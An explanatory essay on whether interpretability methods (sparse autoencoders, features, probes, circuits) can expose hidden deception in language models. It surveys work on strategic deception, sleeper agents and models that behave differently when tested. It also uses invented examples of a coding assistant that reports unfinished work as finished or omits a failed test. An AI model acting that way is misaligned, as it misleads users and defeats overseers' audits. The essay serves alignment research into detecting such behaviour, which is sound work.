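# Does decomposing a neural network's representations leave less room for hidden deception?

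## Representations, their decomposition, and hidden deception

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Programmers set up a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. They don't write the network's internal procedures, and the finished weights come without an explanation of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding one into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals.

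Interest in decomposition comes partly from a worry that a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, might mislead the people who use or test it while everything it writes looks fine. Some researchers argue that each part of the network people come to understand leaves one fewer place where deception could go unnoticed. Others doubt that anyone can detect deception by examining the parts at all. A third group thinks a partial view is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know what the parts are, how researchers find them, and what might be hidden.

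### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them. A network's activations at a given layer are the numbers it computes there while processing a particular input. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input.

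Most language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers all work on the same running vector, one per token, called the residual stream. The standard account of it goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

x_new = x_old + layer(x_old)

Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while MLP layers work on one token at a time. Every layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is a running total of what the earlier layers have put out. This makes it convenient to study, which is partly why Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose it when they decomposed Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Layers also pass information to each other through the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two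 language models, traced cases where an early layer writes information into a small part of the stream and a later layer reads it from there.

### Features and superposition

In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream is 512 numbers wide. Most of these numbers don't stand for a single thing, and neither do most neurons inside the layers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

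So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in the vector, and a feature is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept or property. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". There is good evidence that some concepts work this way, but Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that, in some models, not all of them do.

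A 512-dimensional vector space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but models represent far more than 512 concepts. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

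The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Point the three directions 120 degrees apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−½, √3/2)  d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores features by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results into one vector. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of that vector with the feature's direction (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products), then applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

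- Feature 1 alone, at strength 1, is stored as (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and after ReLU the readings are 1, 0, 0. Recovery is perfect, because the overlap with the other two directions came out negative and ReLU removed it.
- Features 1 and 2 together are stored as (½, √3/2). The readings are ½, ½, 0: the right features at half their strength.
- All three together add up to (0, 0). The network cannot tell this from nothing at all.

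The scheme therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If each of three features is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the network can represent the third feature with very little added error. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks kept only the most important features when features were common, but represented more of them when features were rare, with directions that settled into triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. In the triangle, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension by their measure. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

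### Sparse autoencoders and the remainder

Recovering features from a real model is harder than in the toy network because nobody knows the directions in advance. Even when the directions are known, different combinations of features can produce the same vector. In the triangle, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the vector (1, 0) could be feature 1 at strength 1, or feature 1 at strength 2 with features 2 and 3 at strength 1 each. The usual choice is the sparsest combination, which here is feature 1 alone.

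A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, and b_enc sets a threshold for each. Thanks to the ReLU, a feature is either off, at exactly zero, or on at some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

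x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each dᵢ is the direction the SAE has learned for feature i, scaled to length 1, and b_dec is a constant offset. Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and directions to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term measures inaccuracy. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, is proportional to the total feature strength, and the number λ sets how much it counts relative to inaccuracy. In the triangle, the two explanations of (1, 0) are equally accurate, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the penalty favors the simpler one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active.

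What the SAE fails to reproduce is the remainder, also called reconstruction error. Leaving aside the constant offset,

activation = sum of features + remainder

This equation holds exactly for any SAE, however bad, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. The equation alone is therefore no evidence that the features have captured anything. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, the remainder accounted for up to 35% of the variance in the activations.

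Part of the remainder, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, comes from the training loss itself. If a feature has true strength a and the SAE assigns it strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so training favors understating the feature's strength even when the SAE has its direction exactly right, a known defect called shrinkage. If a is smaller than λ/2, the loss is lowest at f = 0, and the whole feature goes into the remainder. The rest of the remainder comes from features the dictionary never learned and from anything in the activations that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

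### Feature splitting

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary, meaning the number of features it can learn. In an invented example, a small dictionary has one "bird" feature, active on any text about birds. On a sentence about ravens, it reproduces what ravens have in common with other birds and leaves whatever is specific to ravens in the remainder. A larger dictionary trained on the same activations may replace the "bird" feature with separate features for raven, eagle and sparrow, which point in similar directions. When a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into several narrower ones, this is called feature splitting.

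In real dictionaries, one feature often splits into several as the dictionary gets larger. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Two of the three were easy to explain, since one responded mostly to letters and the other to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it picked out base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

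Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is some ideal set of fine-grained features, which small dictionaries summarise. If so, splitting features is harmless because it only shows the same set in more detail, though it is uncertain whether features at any level of detail are real units of the network. Templeton and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility for safety work, which is that different dictionaries might group the fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty differently, and a researcher's conclusions could change with the grouping.

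### Circuits and linear probes

A list of features shows what is present at one layer. A circuit is a set of features, usually across layers, and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) started from a late-layer feature that is active inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. They then traced which features in earlier layers activate it. Templeton and colleagues think a satisfactory account of any safety-relevant feature would probably have to include the circuits it belongs to.

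A linear probe, an older and simpler tool than an SAE, is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property. The researcher collects activations from, say, honest and dishonest answers, then fits a direction w and a threshold b so that w·x + b is positive for activations x from one group and negative for those from the other. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built such probes to detect deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, training one on activations recorded under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. A probe needs no dictionary, but it leaves the rest of the activation unexplained and finds only what somebody thought to label, whereas an SAE can find unlabelled distinctions like the one in the base64 strings.

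### What counts as hidden deception

A model can deceive people without lying to them. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false, and point out that a model can conceal a great deal without telling one. For example, a coding assistant could mislead a user without saying anything false by listing the nineteen tests its program passed and omitting the one it failed.

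In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on a narrower category they call strategic deception: a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes reflexes as well as honest mistakes, hallucinations, and other falsehoods without such an aim. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably just producing a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead. A poker player's bluff does count as strategic deception, because the player is acting on a view of what the opponent will believe.

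Hidden deception is computation that leads a model to mislead people and that the model's outputs and written reasoning do not reveal. This definition includes both automatic and deliberate deception, since the person ends up misinformed either way.

People often confuse four different claims about a model: that it represents the concept of lying, that it can lie, that it is lying now, and that it is disposed to lie later. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing the first three, and their experiments show how much these can differ.

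*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. This shows that the model represents these concepts, as one would expect of any model trained on human writing, since a model needs a representation of betrayal to summarise a play like *Othello*.

The researchers then showed that the model could plan to lie to the user. It did so in its written reasoning when they held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value. Because they induced this behavior, the result gives little evidence about what the model does without intervention.

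Determining whether a model is lying in a particular answer requires evidence about what the model believes, and lies are hard to distinguish from confusion even with full information about the case. Hopkins and colleagues asked models a question in a neutral setting, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. They then used another model, GPT-5, to check the resulting labels against full information about each case, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

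A disposition to lie later is even harder to catch. Smith and colleagues describe the case that worries safety researchers most, a system that feigns helpfulness during testing and acts against people's interests once it is in use. Such a disposition concerns what the weights would do with future inputs, while activations reflect only the current input. If the deceptive computation runs only under certain conditions, the activations may contain nothing deceptive until those conditions hold, so even a perfect detector of present lies could find none during testing.

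### Room for deception

Room for deception is all the computation that can affect a model's behaviour and that nobody has examined and judged. It includes any feature that an SAE has separated out, perhaps into a dictionary of 34 million, but that nobody has looked at. It also includes any part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct but later layers use, and every layer for which nobody has trained an SAE. A direction that no later layer uses does not count, because it cannot affect behaviour.

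Reading a model's outputs does not reduce the room for hidden deception, because very different computations can produce the same words. Suppose one model is always honest and another is honest only when its input looks like a test. They give the same answers on every test, so more tests of the same kind will not separate them, and a model good enough at recognising tests could hide the difference indefinitely. Smith and colleagues report the common argument that we should look inside models because a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by behaviour alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the same reason for building their probes.

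A model's written reasoning is also an output, and it can leave out what decided the answer. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' set-ups, a star next to a multiple-choice option led models to pick it even when it was wrong. When asked to explain their choice, the models gave plausible reasons based on the subject matter and never mentioned the star. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not be lying, since the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to what determined the choice. Either way, the explanation misleads readers, who can't tell from it that the star mattered.

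## The case that decomposition leaves fewer places for deception to hide

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Its activations can't, because the later layers have nothing else to work from. The most hopeful argument for decomposition starts here, and at its strongest it has four premises:

1. Whatever affects the output must pass through the activations of every layer between it and the output, across all token positions. (True by construction.)
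2. A decomposition writes those activations as parts plus a remainder. (True by construction.)
3. People can judge a part once they understand it. (Empirical.)
4. Splitting a part further exposes what its broad label covered. (Empirical.)

If all four hold, then each time someone understands a part, or splits a broad part and checks the pieces, less unexamined computation remains where deception could hide.

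### How firm the premises are

That everything passes through every layer follows from how a transformer works. Let h stand for the residual-stream vectors at all token positions after some layer. The remaining layers receive h and nothing else, so

output = G(h)

where the output is the model's probabilities for the next token, and G is the computation that the remaining layers perform with their fixed weights. Two inputs that produce the same h must therefore produce the same output. If a model answers honestly on a test and dishonestly on a real task, h must differ between the two at every layer. All token positions count because attention layers can fetch information from earlier tokens. A researcher who looked only at the last token's vector could miss something that a later layer is about to fetch.

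That a decomposition gives parts plus a remainder is true by definition, so researchers still have to measure how much the remainder matters.

To judge the parts that decomposition finds, people first need correct labels for them. Templeton and colleagues tested the labels of four features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each feature, a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, read roughly 1,000 pieces of text that activated it and scored from 0 to 3 how well each piece fitted the label. Text that activated a feature strongly fitted its label well, while text that activated it weakly fitted less well. The researchers had picked features that were easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how often labels are right across all features.

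Sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present, was harder to measure. It may be a feature's most important property for detecting deception, because an inactive "lying" feature is reassuring only if that feature reliably activates when the model lies.

There is encouraging evidence that splitting features exposes hidden distinctions. One base64 feature, for example, turned out to respond to strings that decode to readable text. Larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries and nothing related nearby in the smallest. But each split also adds parts, and the amount of unexamined computation shrinks only if people, or tools they trust, check those parts too.

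### A harmless label over a harmful part

An invented example shows how decomposition could expose deception. A coding assistant reports its progress to users accurately 99 times in 100, and the other time it describes unfinished work as finished. At some layer, the model adds the vector (1, 0) to its activations when the report is accurate and (0.8, 0.6) when it is false.

A small dictionary can hold only one feature here. Because accurate reports are much more common, it learns a direction very close to (1, 0). A false report then activates the feature at a strength of about 0.8, and the rest of its vector, about (0, 0.6), goes into the remainder. A reviewer who reads the twenty examples that activate the feature most strongly will see only accurate reports and label the feature "progress reports". Even a random sample of twenty would miss the false reports about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰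 ≈ 0.82).

A larger dictionary has room for both directions, so false reports now have a feature of their own. Every example of that feature that the reviewer reads is a false report, though the reviewer still has to notice that the work was unfinished. The old label, "progress reports", was correct but didn't distinguish false reports from accurate ones. That difference was in the remainder, and splitting the feature moved it into a part that people can read.

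Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of live features, those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million. A deceptive routine that a model seldom runs could easily be too rare for a dictionary of that size.

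### Why every layer matters

Researchers who had correctly labelled every part at one layer could still miss a deceptive plan, because the next layer can form it by combining harmless parts. The Anthropic researcher Chris Olah describes a similar combination in a vision model in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The model's car detector responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and it doesn't exist until a layer combines the two.

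The same could happen with the assistant that lists nineteen passed tests and omits the failed one. Suppose layer 20 of the model has three features, each at strength 0 or 1:

- p: the user has asked for the test results
- q: one test failed
- r: the user is hoping for good news

Layer 21 then computes

omit = ReLU(p + q + r − 2)

The result is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, later layers leave the failed test out of the answer. An honest assistant would have good uses for p, q and r, so a reviewer with a perfect decomposition of layer 20 would approve all three. The activations at layer 20 contain everything needed to compute whether to omit the failed test, but the plan to omit it doesn't exist until layer 21.

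A linear probe could fail to show this difference. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that an image model has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before its dog-head detector. A probe at that earlier layer can predict dog heads very accurately from these, even if the layer has no dog-head feature. In the invented example, a probe on layer 20 could likewise predict the omission from p + q + r. That would be a useful warning, but it would be a mistake to conclude that layer 20 held the plan.

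Features at a single layer can still reveal steps that a model's text leaves out. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it answered Sacramento. They then set each active feature in the middle layer to zero in turn to measure how much the answer depended on it. The five that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions California or the Lakers. These features were also easy to overlook, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th.

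Templeton and colleagues call this a somewhat cherry-picked example. On some other prompts, the features they found mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no interesting steps in between. They suspect that most of the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer. Their preliminary results suggest that SAEs trained on earlier or later layers can reveal steps in various other computations.

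They also believe that many features are spread over several layers, with each layer writing a piece. Since the residual stream is a running total of what the layers write, an SAE can recover a feature whose pieces all come from earlier layers, but it can't properly recover one that later layers have yet to complete.

### From inspecting neurons to listing features

Researchers wanted to examine everything in a network before they used SAEs on language models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by a researcher who had discussed the subject with Olah at length, describes this as a kind of reverse compilation. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into instructions for a machine. A trained network has the instructions, but nobody wrote source code for them. Olah thought people could recover something like source code, perhaps as long as the code of the Linux kernel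 (the core of a computer operating system), if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

The post ranks auditing first among the uses Olah saw for this. Before releasing a model, developers would check what it had learned, and start again if they found something dangerous. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. According to the post, such auditing helps as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. A model that hides its deception from people might well try to deceive the tools too.

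Inspecting every neuron doesn't work if a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text. In the "Strategic Picture" section of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues therefore wanted a method that could list every feature in a network, rather than every neuron. With a complete list, researchers could make claims about all the features at once. They could also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

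Superposition makes the list hard to draw up. If features didn't overlap, a researcher could find one direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, removing everything along d₁ = (1, 0) turns the other two directions into (0, √3/2) and (0, −√3/2). Both lie on the same vertical line, so the researcher would next find the vertical direction, which isn't one of the network's three.

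Elhage and colleagues also suggest that a safety claim based on such a list should be that none of the model's features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. They advise against trying to show that the model has no such features, since any model that understands the world will represent bad behaviour. Even with a complete list of features, someone still has to trace what the relevant ones connect to.

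Olah similarly said in the 2023 talk that safety researchers would like to be able to say a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing X in any situation. The closest Olah could suggest was showing that no feature takes part in the model deliberately doing X. Olah called this goal ambitious and "kind of crazy". Olah worried most about superposition, because a feature that is active only very rarely could change the model's behaviour without anyone noticing. Olah was more hopeful about the size of the task.

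Testing can't rule out hidden deception, because it shows how a model behaves on average over inputs like the ones tested. Olah explains in *Interpretability Dreams* that safety depends on the worst case, including inputs unlike any that people have tried. Nobody can run every input, but a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to cover all of a model's behaviour, an idea Olah describes as vague and highly speculative.

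Decomposition is appealing because it can leave people much less to check. If 300 features can each be on or off, they have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check, but there are still only 300 features. This saves the most work if people can judge features one at a time. If harm comes from combinations, as in the invented example with p, q and r, the number of things to check grows again. A dictionary of 34 million features has more than 500 trillion pairs. Olah hopes that features fall into families, such as "word X in language Y", so that people can understand a whole family together.

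The strategy also assumes that features account for everything, or nearly everything, a network computes. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the strong version of this assumption.

### How to search for deception nobody has labelled

A complete list is a distant goal, and until then researchers would have to search for deception with incomplete ones. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, how this might work. The other guest, Sholto Douglas, worked on Google's Gemini models.

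Patel asked why researchers couldn't simply use a linear probe. Bricken answered that whoever trains a probe has to know what to look for, and that it is easy to pick up the wrong direction in a space with so many dimensions. An SAE finds features without labels, and people interpret them afterwards. Patel objected that the labels people add afterwards could be just as wrong. Bricken granted that researchers might have to narrow the data in ways that resemble training a probe, but said they would still get many directions to compare instead of one.

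Researchers who choose which concepts to look for in a model can choose the wrong ones. Templeton and colleagues recount that people studying Othello-GPT, a small model of the board game Othello, first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here". The model instead represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. An SAE doesn't assume which concepts a model uses, but it can still miss some. Templeton and colleagues also cite a report that SAEs found only 9 of 180 expected board features in Othello-GPT.

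They also compared features with probes on a few concepts, building each probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find the feature. They couldn't interpret any of the probe directions, and in most cases they couldn't use them to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the feature worked. They caution that this may apply only when examples are few. Later negative results have weakened the general case for SAEs, but Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that these results mostly concern acting on concepts people already know, and that SAEs are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. If they are right, Bricken's argument is strongest for forms of deception that nobody has thought of.

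Bricken suggested searching from coarse to fine. Starting from 1,000 neurons, a researcher might train a dictionary of 2,000 broad features, which takes little compute. One of these features might stand for biology, while a feature for anthrax might appear only in a dictionary of a million features. The researcher could collect the inputs that activate the biology feature and split only that part of the space, instead of training the whole large dictionary. If the million features were spread evenly over the 2,000 broad ones, the biology branch would have only 500 features.

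This relies on related features pointing in similar directions. Douglas worried that the anthrax feature might turn up under something like coffee cans. Bricken said he would be very surprised by that, but that researchers needed to test it. Deception is harder to find than anthrax because it's less clear which branch to open. In the invented example with the coding assistant, the false reports were under "progress reports", and someone looking for deception might never have searched there.

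Bricken proposed raising an alarm when a strange feature becomes active for the first time. This would avoid having to choose a branch, and nobody would need to know in advance what the feature meant. But an SAE learns its features from the activations in its training data, so it would have had no chance to learn a feature for a deceptive computation that never ran on that data. The alarm might also go off constantly, since harmless features, such as one for an obscure village, can be active for the first time too.

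The most speculative proposal was to look for the space that a new behaviour takes up. At the time, Bricken's team was applying SAEs to "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when given a secret trigger. Features share a crowded space, so adding one may push others aside. For example, three features in a plane fit best 120 degrees apart. Four fit best 90 degrees apart, so adding a fourth would move the existing ones. By decomposing a model before and after further training, researchers might therefore find a region that the other features had moved away from, even if no input they had tried activated it. They could then activate that region artificially or search for an input that did so.

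If this worked, it would find a hidden disposition before the disposition showed in the model's behaviour, which reading activations on ordinary inputs can't do. But it requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and Bricken presented it as a hypothesis.

### Spare circuits, wrong labels and alien concepts

Patel doubted that finding one deception circuit would be enough, since a network might contain others that do the same job. Bricken had already given an example of such redundancy. Given a sentence like "Mary and Jim went to the store, Jim gave the object to", a model uses a known circuit of attention heads to predict "Mary". When researchers disable that circuit, other heads take over.

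Testing a network by removing one part at a time can miss redundant parts. Suppose parts A and B can each produce a lie without the other. The network still lies when either one is removed, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither is involved. Bricken replied that researchers can run the same network as often as they like, with any part disabled, and so work out both the main circuits and their backups. They can catch A and B this way if they remove both together. But 1,000 candidate parts form 499,500 pairs, and there may be more than one backup, in which case removing pairs would not be enough.

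Patel also asked how anyone could be sure of the labels, especially once models produce work that people can't follow, such as a change to a program a million lines long. Bricken hoped that AI models would write the labels and test them. A model can edit some text, predict whether the edit will activate the feature, and check. In some cases, models' labels were already more precise than people's. One person had described a feature as responding to Latin words, while a model specified Latin words that define plants.

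Later evidence supports Patel's worry. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game to elicit lies from 38 models and found that automatically labelled deception features failed both activation and steering tests. Unlabelled features, taken together, did provide a signal for detecting whether a model was complying. This suggests that the activations contained useful information and that the problem was with the labels. Olah had warned in 2023 that people who rely on AI to audit AI also need some reason to trust the auditor.

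Patel's hardest question was whether people could understand the relevant concepts. Deception is a human idea, but a very capable model might do harm in ways for which people have no concept. Bricken thought that researchers could describe such a model's representations more coarsely until they made sense, just as a chess player who makes a superhuman move should be able to break it down into reasons. Patel wasn't sure that an understandable version always exists. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives some reason for doubt, since Olah expected models' concepts to become clearer up to about human level and then increasingly alien.

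Bricken's answer also weakens the premise that splitting features exposes what a broad label covers. If people can understand a model's features only by merging them under broad labels, the merging may hide the distinctions that splitting would reveal.

Bricken said that interpretability would need much more progress before it could comfortably justify releasing a hypothetical GPT-7. The ideal would be a circuit that "lights up when the model knows that it's not telling the full truth" but stays inactive when the model is only thinking about another person's beliefs, for instance to help a student write to a professor.

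### The deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that SAEs could find features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. These included features for secrecy, treacherous turns, biding one's time, manipulation, insincere praise and scam emails. The model normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but it wrote one when the researchers held the scam feature at ten times its highest observed value. Such experiments provide more evidence than finding text that matches a feature's label, because they show that the feature can affect what the model does.

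One case study came closer to detecting deception that was already there. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though it can't forget a word that is still in its input. They examined the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they held that feature at twice its highest value, the model revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

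The researchers say they might not have predicted that the conflict feature would be active, which supports Bricken's case for features that nobody chose in advance. But they already knew the reply was untrue when they looked, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature would have alerted someone who didn't know. An internal conflict also needn't involve a lie.

Templeton and colleagues warn that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, because people already knew that models could behave in such ways, especially when users get around their safety training. Researchers need to find out when the features are active. A feature for harmful AI might be active because the model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. The study didn't show that any of the features were useful for safety.

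Many SAE features respond both to discussions of a concept and to instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, is active on essays about insecure code and on insecure code itself. If deception works the same way, an SAE trained on text about lying might also detect actual lies, which gave the researchers some hope of catching deception that an SAE has never seen. They were similarly encouraged that features learned from text alone responded to pictures of the same things.

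The study was still far from listing all of the model's features. There were too many features to inspect one by one, so the researchers searched for relevant ones, mostly by giving the model prompts on a chosen topic and seeing which features became active. Many features were also missing. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of a full set. Finding every feature at every layer with their methods would have taken much more computing power than training the model.

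## The case that deception cannot be read off the parts

Olah's ideal was a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers doubt that even this list, with every feature correctly labeled, would show whether the model deceives people. They think deception may be something the whole model does without any one part being deceptive, much as a company's accounts can mislead investors even when every entry is accurate.

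### Some features or all features

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made part of this argument in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The essay separates two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many of the things they compute with as directions in activation space, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Finding more directions adds little support for the strong claim, because we would also expect to find them if only the weak claim were true.

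Checking every feature for safety also requires that people can understand each direction in isolation, an assumption Smith calls monosemanticity. This assumption could be false even if the strong claim were true. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, and a network might devote a direction to such a count. The count would matter to the computation, but a reviewer reading the texts that activate the direction would probably not recognize it, because it corresponds to nothing in the text.

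The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong claim with monosemanticity. If it holds, a large enough list of features completely describes the model, and checking the whole list makes sense. Reviewers who have approved every feature can conclude that the model contains nothing dangerous only if anything dangerous would have had to appear as a feature they would recognise. Someone who finds a single worrying feature doesn't need to assume this. Smith therefore thinks that feature-finding may be perfectly useful for existence proofs, but objects to treating it as a source of exhaustive guarantees.

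### What a system can know without representing it

Smith's main reason for doubt is that a system can know something that none of its parts represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess player, for example, may have a mental picture of the board, but still has to know which moves are legal on it. A second picture would leave the same problem, so at some point there must be machinery that gets the moves right without relying on another picture.

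Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. Suppose it picks move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave better results for A on average. The program represents its decision somewhere, but may not represent the reasons for it anywhere. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and uses chess only to show that tacit knowledge is possible.

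Goals can also be tacit. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though it has no representation of that goal. If a model's tendency to deceive were similarly tacit, a search for a deception feature would not find it.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", because the regress of mental chessboards was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. Smith also thinks the field has largely moved away from the hypothesis and now treats SAEs more as tools for exploration. The regress does show that some of a model's knowledge must be tacit, but it doesn't show which knowledge, and deception may not be included.

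One of the essay's smaller doubts has weakened. Smith presumed that a network can retrieve only a limited number of features from superposition, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number a layer can store as directions grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The proof doesn't establish that a network actually stores everything as directions.

### Beliefs and algorithms

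In 2025 Smith and Eleni Angelou applied this reasoning to deception in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. They distinguish two ways of describing a system. An intentional description attributes mental states such as beliefs and desires to it, as in "it believes that it is raining." An algorithmic description, which includes features and circuits, lays out how the system carries out a task. Strategic deception belongs to the intentional description, because a deceiver acts on beliefs about what others think and how they will react. To find deception among the features, researchers therefore need to know how the two descriptions connect, which Smith and Angelou say nobody has worked out.

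This argument uses Dennett's account of belief, on which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Whether a model is deceiving someone then depends partly on what the model would have done if that person had known more, or if the model had wanted something else. People can't determine this from a single activation without an account of how that activation would have changed the model's behaviour in those situations.

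The connection might still be simple. Some models have a direction that reliably makes them refuse a request, so a researcher can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a reading of that direction. Angelou and Smith call this a simple correspondence, and think much work on SAEs quietly assumes that one will exist for every mental state of interest. They describe other possibilities:

- The model might build deception out of simpler states, each of which has its own correspondence.
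- It might have several overlapping mechanisms for the same state, and use different ones depending on how someone phrases a question.
- The state might emerge from the system as a whole. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, shapes called gliders travel across the grid, although none of the rules mentions gliders.

In the last case, looking for the part that deceives could be a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way they are all organised.

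Smith and colleagues offer the extreme case of a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might look like strategic lies to an observer, but the table would store those answers in the same way as the rest. Nobody could build such a table for realistic conversations, since storing every possible output of GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The example shows only that deceptive behaviour doesn't logically require a deceptive mechanism.

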